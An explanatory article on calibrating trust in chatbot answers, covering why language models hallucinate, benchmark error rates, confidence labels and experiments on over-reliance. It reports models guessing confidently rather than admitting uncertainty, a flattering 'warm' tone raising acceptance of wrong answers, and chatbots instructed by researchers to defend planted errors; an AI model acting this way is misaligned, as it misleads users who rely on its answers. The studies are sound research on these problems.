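# How far to trust a chatbot's answer, and why a one-time answer is hard to check again

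## What does it mean to trust a chatbot's answer the right amount?

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. People ask chatbots about symptoms, tax rules, old films and bus connections, usually because they don't already know the answer, so they often can't easily tell whether the reply is right. They can believe it, check it somewhere else or ignore it. Researchers studied the same choice for decades with autopilots and factory controllers, and much of their vocabulary also applies to chatbots.

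Many people now have to decide every day how far to trust a chatbot's answer. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (when the question was worded slightly differently), and that 24% use them daily. Searching for information was the most common purpose, at 42% of all adults, and 20% had asked for medical advice. Sixty per cent read the AI summaries above search results, so many people read machine-written answers without opening a chatbot. A poll by the research organisation KFF, reported in ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), found that 29% turn to AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. Fewer people use chatbots for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of US adults did so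 at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Of those who ever get news this way, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM). Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to give helpful replies. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and the system picks one of the likely ones, repeating this until the answer is complete. Because the choice usually involves chance, the same question can get a different answer the next time.

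A chatbot can answer from the model alone, relying entirely on patterns learned in training, with no stored pages to look up. It can also use retrieval, which means it searches the web or a private collection for documents and the model writes its answer using passages from them. Retrieval supplies fresher and more specific material, but the model still writes piece by piece and can misread a good passage or repeat a bad one.

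This way of writing explains why a wrong answer can read as well as a right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed that predicting the next word leads to false statements even when the training text contains no errors. A model learns spelling and grammar almost perfectly because their patterns recur everywhere, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the date appears once or never in the training text, the model has little information about it and will still produce a plausible date. In a simplified setting, the researchers proved that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same model would rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals are mentioned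 often. So the model learns best the features that make an answer sound competent, while the name or number the reader wanted may be only a plausible guess.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of PGGB, which stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain. Three popular chatbots expanded the abbreviation in three different ways, one as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and none said it did not know. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Later stages of training reduce them, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than an otherwise equal model that sometimes declines to answer, and developers choose between models partly by these scores.

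### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

In everyday speech, "I trust it" can describe a feeling or a habit. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems, separates the two. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an adviser, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does, which for a chatbot means accepting an answer or acting on it.

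Whether people rely on a chatbot depends on more than whether they trust it. Someone may trust a chatbot but read the timetable on the wall because that is quicker, or distrust it and still paste its answer into a report due in ten minutes. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. A survey of how much people trust chatbots therefore does not measure how often they act on the answers.

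People over-rely on a chatbot when they accept wrong answers and under-rely on it when they reject right ones. Researchers measure over-reliance by the share of wrong answers a person accepts, and under-reliance by the share of right answers a person rejects. Ibrahim and colleagues point out a weakness in both measures. A person who accepts an answer may already have thought the same thing, in which case they didn't rely on the AI. Some experimenters therefore ask people for their own answer first and count how often they switch to the AI's. For numerical questions, they can compute a "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 100, is told 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half. Prior agreement is less of a problem when people have no view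 of their own, as with much of what they ask chatbots.

### Calibration and discrimination

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of question, a person with calibrated trust expects it to be right about that often. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Their examples come from older machines. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

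Trust can be right on average and still not follow differences in capability closely. Lee and See call how finely it follows them resolution. When resolution is poor, a large change in a system's capability barely changes a person's trust. They also describe two kinds of specificity. Trust has functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions of a system instead of the whole, and temporal specificity when it follows changes from one moment or situation to the next. With a chatbot, a person whose trust is specific might believe its answers about French grammar but doubt what it says about a small museum's opening hours.

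Trusting single answers correctly depends on discrimination, the ability to tell an adviser's right answers from its wrong ones. A person can have the right overall level of trust and almost no discrimination. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and a user accepts 85 of the right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The user's overall trust looks about right, because they accept 93% of the answers and the chatbot is 90% accurate. Yet they accept 80% of the wrong answers (over-reliance) and reject 5.6% of the right ones, or 5 of 90 (under-reliance). The table compares this user with two others who also accept 93 answers.

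| User | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user in the example | 85 | 8 | 80% | 5.6% |
| Someone who picks 93 answers nearly at random | 84 | 9 | 90% | 6.7% |
| Someone with good discrimination | 90 | 3 | 30% | 0% |

The user in the example rejects one more wrong answer and one fewer right answer than the near-random picker. The user still decides correctly only 87 times (85 right answers accepted, 2 wrong ones rejected), whereas someone who believed everything would be correct 90 times. The doubting caught two errors but discarded five right answers, so it was worthwhile if believing a falsehood does more than two and a half times as much harm as discarding a truth.

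ABC News reported that in the KFF poll, 56% of people who use AI for health information at least monthly were confident they could tell true information from false. The figure measures only their confidence, and they could be mistaken.

Lee and See name three kinds of information that well-judged trust might come from. These are performance, or the system's record of getting things right; process, or how the system works and whether its method suits the task; and purpose, or what its designers built it for. A pilot learns a good deal about all three in training. A chatbot's user often never finds out whether last week's answer was correct, and so has little record of performance to judge by. Knowing roughly how the model writes helps a little, since it suggests which kinds of fact are more likely to be wrong, but the user still can't tell from that whether a particular date is right.

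### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything, and on most questions nobody should. A small calculation shows when a check pays. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss that a person avoids by not acting on a wrong answer, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, and *c* the cost of the check in money or time. Acting without a check carries an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Checking costs *c* for certain, and the loss still occurs when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, which happens with probability *p* × (1 − *d*). The check is the cheaper course on average when

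*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a check that finds four errors in five takes someone twenty minutes, which costs £5 at £15 an hour. With £500 at stake, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × £500 = £20, so it is worth doing. With £50 at stake, the expected loss it prevents is only £2, which is less than the check costs. The break-even stake is £125.

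The share of errors a check finds matters as much as the chance of error. If the same twenty minutes went on a check that finds only one error in ten, the stakes would have to exceed £1,000 to justify it. A glance that finds one error in ten but costs ten pence is worthwhile when the stakes are £20 or more. The formula leaves out the possibility that a check will cast doubt on a right answer. Where that happens often, the expected damage should be added to the cost of the check.

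People do not consciously work through this formula, but the research that Ibrahim and colleagues review suggests that they weigh similar things: how likely the model is to be right, how likely they themselves are to be right, and how much the outcome matters. In principle, a chatbot could do some of this weighing for them by declining to answer when an error would be serious. Kalai and colleagues tested this on four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions and stating the scoring in the prompt. For example, if a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining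 every question. Although those models are a year old, the result is a reason to be careful about assuming that a chatbot will decline to answer when the stakes are high.

### How often current chatbots are wrong

*p* is the hardest number to supply. There are many published error rates, but they differ so much that anyone using one has to know what the testers asked and how they counted errors.

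Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall of difficult facts in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. In December 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it got about 12% wrong and declined or partly answered the remaining 9% or so. Progress has been quick. On an earlier version of the test, *AA-Omniscience*, the best model in the first part of 2026 got 57% right, and Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

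The same test also gives a much higher figure for the same model, its "hallucination rate," which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers divided by all answers that were not right. For Claude Fable 5.2, that is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. The model therefore gives a wrong answer to 12% of the questions in this set, and to 57% of those it fails to answer correctly. A model can have a low hallucination rate and still get few answers right, since a model that declined every question would score zero.

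Some models decline to answer much more readily than others. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, compared them with three frontier models on short factual questions in English and Arabic. Two of the three frontier models almost always guessed when they could not answer correctly. A newer model may also decline less often than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to documents, and so gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Users who learned how far to trust the older model would therefore get more errors from the newer one.

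Chatbots make fewer errors in ordinary use than on such tests. In 2025 OpenAI measured errors in real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing switched on, and published the results as *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. For GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, 4.5% of individual claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the older GPT-4o the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. Whether you count claims or responses makes a large difference for GPT-4o, because a response makes several claims and a major error in any of them counts against the whole response.

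Later models have improved on these, but the improvement is hard to convert into an error rate for everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol makes roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI picked these prompts because models tend to fail on them, and it warns that the rates do not reflect normal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further substantial drop in errors on the user-flagged conversations, with the same warning.

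The health results in that system card show how much a score can depend on the choice of questions. OpenAI grades answers to health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.5 out of 100 on one version of the test, 64.7 on a version for clinicians and 36.6 on a selection of hard cases. A reader's impression of the chatbot would therefore depend heavily on which score they saw. These scores are not error rates, because an answer also loses points for what it leaves out.

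The wording of a question matters too, especially when the question contains a mistake. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked small, openly available models about invented concepts. The models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% to 73.3%, and the models that most often declined to explain invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones. *HalluScore* (2026), which tested models in Arabic, most of them now outdated, found that plain knowledge questions were the safest and that every model made errors on questions with a false premise or confusing phrasing. Both tests used weaker systems than today's best, so their percentages are a poor guide to a current chatbot, but the direction of the effect is more likely to last. "Why did the council ban bicycles in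 1974?" is a riskier question than "Did the council ban bicycles in 1974?", because answering the first directly means accepting that the ban happened.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no findable answer, so accuracy cannot reach 100% however good models become, although a model can always decline to answer. A person deciding whether to check needs the *p* for their particular question, as they worded it, to the chatbot they asked. With the £5 check from before, a 1% chance of error makes checking worthwhile only if a wrong answer would cost more than £625. At 30%, checking is worthwhile from about £21. Using one average for both would lead to wasted checks on the safe question and too few on the risky one.

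## What do people go by when they decide whether to believe or check an answer?

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely know how likely the answer is to be wrong, so they judge it by what they can see and what they already think. They can see whether the answer sounds plausible, how long and how friendly it is, and whether it includes a phrase such as "I'm not sure". They also have an opinion of chatbots and a sense of how much an error would matter. A cue helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it tends to differ between the two. A cue that makes every answer more believable will increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance.

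Researchers have tested many of these cues, but they measured different things. Some asked people how much they trusted an answer or how likely it was to be right. Others recorded whether people accepted the answer, checked it, or ended up with the right answer themselves. A cue can change one of these without changing the others.

### Plausibility and stakes

Many people say they check when an answer sounds wrong or when a mistake would have serious consequences. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, mostly with open questions about their use of ChatGPT. Of the 187 who had used it, 38% said they always verify its answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do.

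A quarter of the participants said they decided based on the consequences of an error. One was more likely to check when a wrong answer would have a large impact, when they couldn't test it against their own knowledge, and when it seemed illogical. This is close to working out whether a check is worth the effort, since it considers both the harm an error would do and how likely an error is. Another wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% for information that had to be correct. High stakes are a good reason to check, but they don't make an answer less likely to be right, unless important questions also happen to be harder. This participant seems to have used "trust" to mean being willing to go ahead without checking.

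Others went by how an answer sounded. "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct", one wrote. About two thirds of the participants had noticed hallucinations, and 58% of those said they had recognized them by poor content, such as a contradiction. Ryser and colleagues consider intuition a useful quick filter but warn that it can give people unwarranted confidence. Its main weakness is that it catches only the errors that sound wrong. A hallucinated name or date often looks plausible, and a person who knows nothing about the subject has no reason to find it strange. The survey can't measure how often this happens, because people can only describe the errors they noticed.

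People's reports of their own checking also call for some caution. Some participants who claimed to verify everything also said they relied on ChatGPT's summaries without question. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,000 US adults who use chatbots at least monthly, found a very different share who "always" check. Only 14 said they always verified responses, and 39 said they never did. The survey asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as looking for more information online or asking someone with expertise. This probably explains much of the difference, because it is easier to say that you always verify than that you always take a particular step.

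The Americans gave similar reasons for checking. The most common was wanting to be sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%), followed by wanting to be sure before passing the information on (52.2%). Fewer cited high stakes (38.9%). But stakes clearly mattered when Warren and colleagues asked on which topics it would be important to know that a chatbot was unsure. For health, 79% said it would be, as did 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial decisions, compared with 59% for everyday needs such as recipes.

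### Opinions of chatbots, and a friendly tone

People also judge an answer by what they already think of the chatbot. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5. The average was 3.43 among students who used it more than once a week and 2.85 among those who used it less. Frequent use may build trust, or people who trust ChatGPT may use it more. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than the others did (3.06 against 3.35). How human-like ChatGPT seemed did not predict trust. The study measured only trust, so it can't show whether the more trusting students accepted more wrong answers.

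In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) observed 199 people as they each answered six multiple-choice questions, with four options per question and access to a chatbot. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1, gave the right answer to three questions, chosen at random, and a wrong answer to the other three. The researchers selected questions that chatbots and search results often get wrong. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, whose later test became more famous.

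Each participant was also randomly assigned a neutral or a warm chatbot for the whole session. The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral chatbot's answers so that the facts stayed the same. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants saw the chatbot's answer automatically and had to report which option it had chosen, to make sure everyone read it. They could then send the chatbot more messages, press a button for a web search, or go anywhere else online. A browser extension logged the pages they visited, which is more reliable than asking people afterwards whether they had checked.

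The logs show that most people either checked every answer or checked none. For each of the six questions, 82 participants opened at least one page that was not an AI tool or an AI summary. Another 63 never did, and 54 did so for only some questions. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it (*p* = 0.92).

The participants described themselves as much more selective than they appeared in the logs. Of the 199, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. That is about twice as many as actually varied their use of ordinary web pages. This doesn't strictly contradict the logs, because some of them may have thought all six questions needed a check, or may have used another AI tool to check.

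The table gives the main results as changes in odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so "× 2" would turn an even chance into odds of two to one, which is a 67% chance. An asterisk marks results that would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* below 0.05). The rows for trust, difficulty and knowledge show the effect of a typical difference between participants (one standard deviation).

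| | Accepting a wrong answer | Accepting a right answer | Finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | Opening a non-AI page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | × 2.0* | × 1.7* | × 0.7* | × 0.07* |
| Warm instead of neutral chatbot | × 2.1* | × 1.9 | × 0.7 | × 0.6 |
| Thinking the question hard for the chatbot | × 0.15* | × 0.2* | × 2.5* | × 1.5* |
| Knowing more AI terms | × 0.9 | × 0.9 | × 1.5* | × 1.8 |

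Trust had by far the largest effect on checking. An increase in trust of one standard deviation (1.15 points on a seven-point scale) cut the odds of opening a non-AI page to about a fifteenth of what they had been (coefficient −2.72, *p* < 0.001). For someone with an even chance of checking, that would lower the chance to about 6%. The more trusting participants were also less likely to consult other AI tools, but more likely to send messages to the experiment's own chatbot, whose advice they were supposed to be evaluating. People with the same level of trust still differed greatly in how readily they checked.

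Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude participants already had, but they measured it after the six questions. A participant who had opened other pages and found the chatbot contradicted three times might well have rated it lower. One participant wrote that the chatbots were "mostly wrong" and therefore not trustworthy. Prior trust probably did affect checking, but some of the association may exist because checking made people less trusting.

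Trust made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong, so trusting participants had less under-reliance and more over-reliance, without better discrimination. Over all six questions, trust had no detectable effect on accuracy (*p* = 0.45). People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but they also rejected many right ones. Knowing terms such as "hallucination" and "token" was more useful. It raised the odds of finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong and did not detectably lower them when it was right, although it did not make people significantly more likely to check.

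The warm tone about doubled the odds that people accepted a wrong answer (coefficient 0.72, *p* = 0.030), though the data are compatible with anything from a very small increase to almost a fourfold one. The estimate for right answers was nearly as large and only just missed significance (*p* = 0.057), so warmth seems more likely to have made people agree with the chatbot in general, although Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's tone, and four of those disliked it. If it affected the others, they either didn't notice or didn't think it worth mentioning.

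Warmth had no detectable effect on checking or on whether people got the right answer. People could accept more wrong answers without getting more questions wrong partly because those who rejected the chatbot's wrong option could still choose one of two other wrong options. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest loss of accuracy. The difference in tone was modest too, since participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

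People who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate. Those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but the same person did no better on questions where they used such tools more than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who consults them. The situation was unusual, because the chatbot was wrong half the time and most people who started the survey left when they learned they would have to install the tracking extension. The results are therefore better evidence of the direction of the cues' effects than of how often people check answers in daily life.

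### Can a chatbot tell people how sure it is?

If people can't judge an answer from its content, the chatbot might help by stating how sure it is. Several participants in the survey by Ryser and colleagues asked for a confidence score beside each answer. For such a score to help, the system needs a usable estimate of its own reliability, and people need to understand the score.

The probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers can be used to estimate the chance that its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) call this estimate "model confidence". They compare it with "human confidence", a person's estimate of the same chance after reading only the model's text. Their "calibration gap" is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence match the model's accuracy. Their "discrimination gap"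 is the difference in how well the two separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

To measure calibration, the researchers group answers by confidence, find the difference in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average these differences, weighting them by group size. Suppose people are 80% confident in 50 answers, of which 30 are right, and 60% confident in another 50, of which 25 are right. The differences are 20 and 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is 15 points, or 0.15. To measure discrimination, they calculate the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

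In the main experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers, with explanations written by one of three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Some participants saw the model's ordinary explanation, while others saw versions of three different lengths that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The last column under each measure in the table shows how people did when this wording matched the model's confidence.

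| Model | Calibration error: model | People, ordinary text | People, matched wording | Discrimination: model | People, ordinary text | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With the ordinary explanations, people were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities distinguished them much better, so the models had useful information that didn't reach the reader. The calibration and discrimination gaps are worth measuring separately because, with GPT-4o mini, people's calibration error was almost as low as the model's, but their discrimination was as poor as with the older models.

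On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error came mainly from believing the models too much. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the three models got only 50–63% of the selected questions right. GPT-4o mini got 85% right on a larger sample of trivia questions, so the same confidence would probably have looked less excessive on an ordinary mix.

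Across the three models, people grew more confident in the answers with each increase in the length of the explanation, but they did not get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest versions gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. Discrimination, the measure of how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest versions. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may contribute, because developers train models on people's preferences and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers.

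The wording of the explanation also strongly affected people's confidence. They were least confident after "I am not sure" and most confident after "I am sure", whichever model had written the explanation. Unlike length, this wording can indicate whether the answer is right, if it matches the model's confidence. When it did, people's calibration error fell and their discrimination improved for all three models, though for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 they still did worse than the models on both measures.

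The table probably overstates these improvements somewhat. Participants saw the different wordings regardless of the model's confidence, and Steyvers and colleagues afterwards kept only the judgements where wording and confidence happened to match. They also chose the cut-off points between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. But when they tried many other cut-offs for GPT-3.5, average discrimination was still 0.65 and average calibration error 0.20, both better than with the ordinary explanations. A chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence would therefore probably still help people judge its answers.

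Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgement of its answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants had little knowledge of their own to fall back on, and learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't show which answer is right. Outside an experiment, a person who reads "I am not sure" could look elsewhere, but this study did not test that.

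### What does "85% confident" mean?

Most of the eight young chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred a percentage to a phrase like "somewhat sure" because it looked more exact, but they disagreed about what the number meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One interviewee thought high confidence meant that the system had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified". Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

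These readings lead to different decisions. Suppose a chatbot lists ten facts about a medicine and marks its answer "85% confident". A reader who takes this as the chance that the whole answer is right will expect about 15 in 100 such answers to contain a mistake. A reader who takes it as the share of statements that are accurate will expect one or two mistakes in this answer. Someone who thinks it describes how closely the answer follows its source may still worry about the source. Someone who thinks the chatbot has checked everything will see little reason to check again.

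People can read the number in so many ways because the label doesn't show what it is 85% of, and they can't work that out from the answer. If the figure is a chance of being right, it describes how often answers with that score are correct, but a person who has asked one question sees only one of those answers. Developers also produce such numbers in different ways. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes systems that use the probabilities of the model's words, ask the model to state its own confidence, or compare several answers to the same question. "85%" could therefore mean different things in two chatbots.

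Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what a confidence score means and how the system calculated it. One of their interviewees wanted the chatbot to highlight the parts of an answer that needed checking, and interviewees often wanted sources too, so that they could see what the confidence was based on. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer among the 1,000 people surveyed, who more often looked online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. But the interviewees admitted that opening a source can feel like too much work.

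### Do confidence labels and sources change what people think or do?

Warren and colleagues then compared several indicators in an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and one chatbot answer, which was either right or wrong. The questions were about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation, and the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose that was five times too high.

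Some participants saw no indicator. Others saw a small label marking confidence as high or low, a more prominent bubble with the same information, or a percentage (85% or 30%). The remaining groups saw icons for sources, alone or with wording such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". Participants then rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot's responses on five-point scales. The researchers did not measure whether anyone would have acted on the answer or checked it.

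People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers 3.63. Confidence labels affected ratings about as much as correctness did, with answers marked as high confidence averaging 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Yet in the survey, which drew on a similar group of Americans, 95% of people were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy.

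The type of indicator made only a small difference. Small confidence labels and source icons received the most trust and percentages the least, although the interviewees had mostly preferred percentages. Source icons combined with confidence wording scored highest when people rated whether they had enough information to evaluate the answer, but people may have felt informed without being any better at spotting an error. No two indicators differed reliably in how accurate they made the answer seem.

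Participants also trusted the medical answers less than the gardening and physics ones, so the stakes made them more careful. But in the groups that saw a confidence indicator, they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones on medical questions than on the other topics. Their caution lowered their ratings of right medical answers as well as wrong ones.

The researchers then told the participants whether the answer had been right and asked about trust again. This time the type of indicator made no detectable difference, while correctness accounted for nearly half of the variation in trust. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell somewhat more when the chatbot had seemed confident.

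A simple explanation is that a confidence label hints at whether an answer is right, and people have little use for the hint once they know. The second set of questions also asked people to consider what they had just learned, and the first effects were small enough to vanish easily. Labels could still have a lasting effect in daily life. People who ask a chatbot something often never find out whether the answer was right, so nothing may replace the first impression that a label created.

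This experiment also could not show how much an accurate indicator would help. The researchers put high and low confidence labels on right and wrong answers alike, so the labels contained no information about which answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's own confidence, which is a likely reason their participants became better at judging answers.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how people used more detailed signals of uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer written in advance by GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty about each one. Participants could open links and search the web before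 answering, so the study measured whether they accepted the model's answer, whether they checked it, and whether their own answer was right.

Shading individual words to show uncertainty made people agree with the chatbot more. Perhaps people assume that the rest of an answer is correct when only a few words are red, although a model can assign high confidence to its wording even when the fact is wrong. A single score, or a score for each step, did not increase agreement, but both made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately kept the overconfident scores that current methods often produce. They also calculated and displayed uncertainty differently in each group, so the amount of detail may not explain all the differences between the groups.

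Seeing the scores for each step also led people to do less checking through web searches and links. The scores might have shown them where to check, but they seem to have partly replaced checking.

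## How often do people accept wrong answers or reject right ones?

Researchers measure how often people misjudge a chatbot's answers by giving them advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and recording whether they follow it. In the experiments below, over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) ranges from 32% to 85%, and under-reliance (rejecting right advice) from 7% to 53%. Differences between the tasks explain part of this variation, and how researchers count explains much of the rest.

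### When the chatbot is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, 359 people each attempted seven such puzzles. A third worked alone, and the others had a chat window running GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation.

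People with a chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 79.8% of its wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of its right ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

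Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 80% figure probably overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own. Someone who had already thought of "ten cents" before reading it in the chat still counts as having followed the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, since it compares people who had the chatbot with people who didn't. That comparison also includes the many cases where people had the chat but didn't open it, so the effect when they did was probably larger.

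An earlier experiment used a mistake that the model made naturally, rather than a planted one. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied in sentences. On routine pairs, both groups chose correctly more than nine times in ten, and the LLM group finished faster.

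The last pair included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to report this car's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the space with the seats down, so the roomier car looked smaller. Only 47% of the people with the LLM tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with ordinary search. Fewer than a hundred people answered this single question, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is too large to attribute to chance. The error was also hard to notice because the figure was real but described the wrong seat arrangement.

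### What people do when they over-rely

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in how people work. They recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people, recruited from two universities, who did three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had up to 15 minutes for each task.

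The researchers planted plausible errors in all three tasks. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking of the survival items, 11 altered facts from the article and 20 false details about Copenhagen, such as incorrect admission prices. The researchers told it to defend these errors if anyone questioned them. For the article and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in a person's finished work. For the survival task, it was how much worse a person did with the chatbot than without it.

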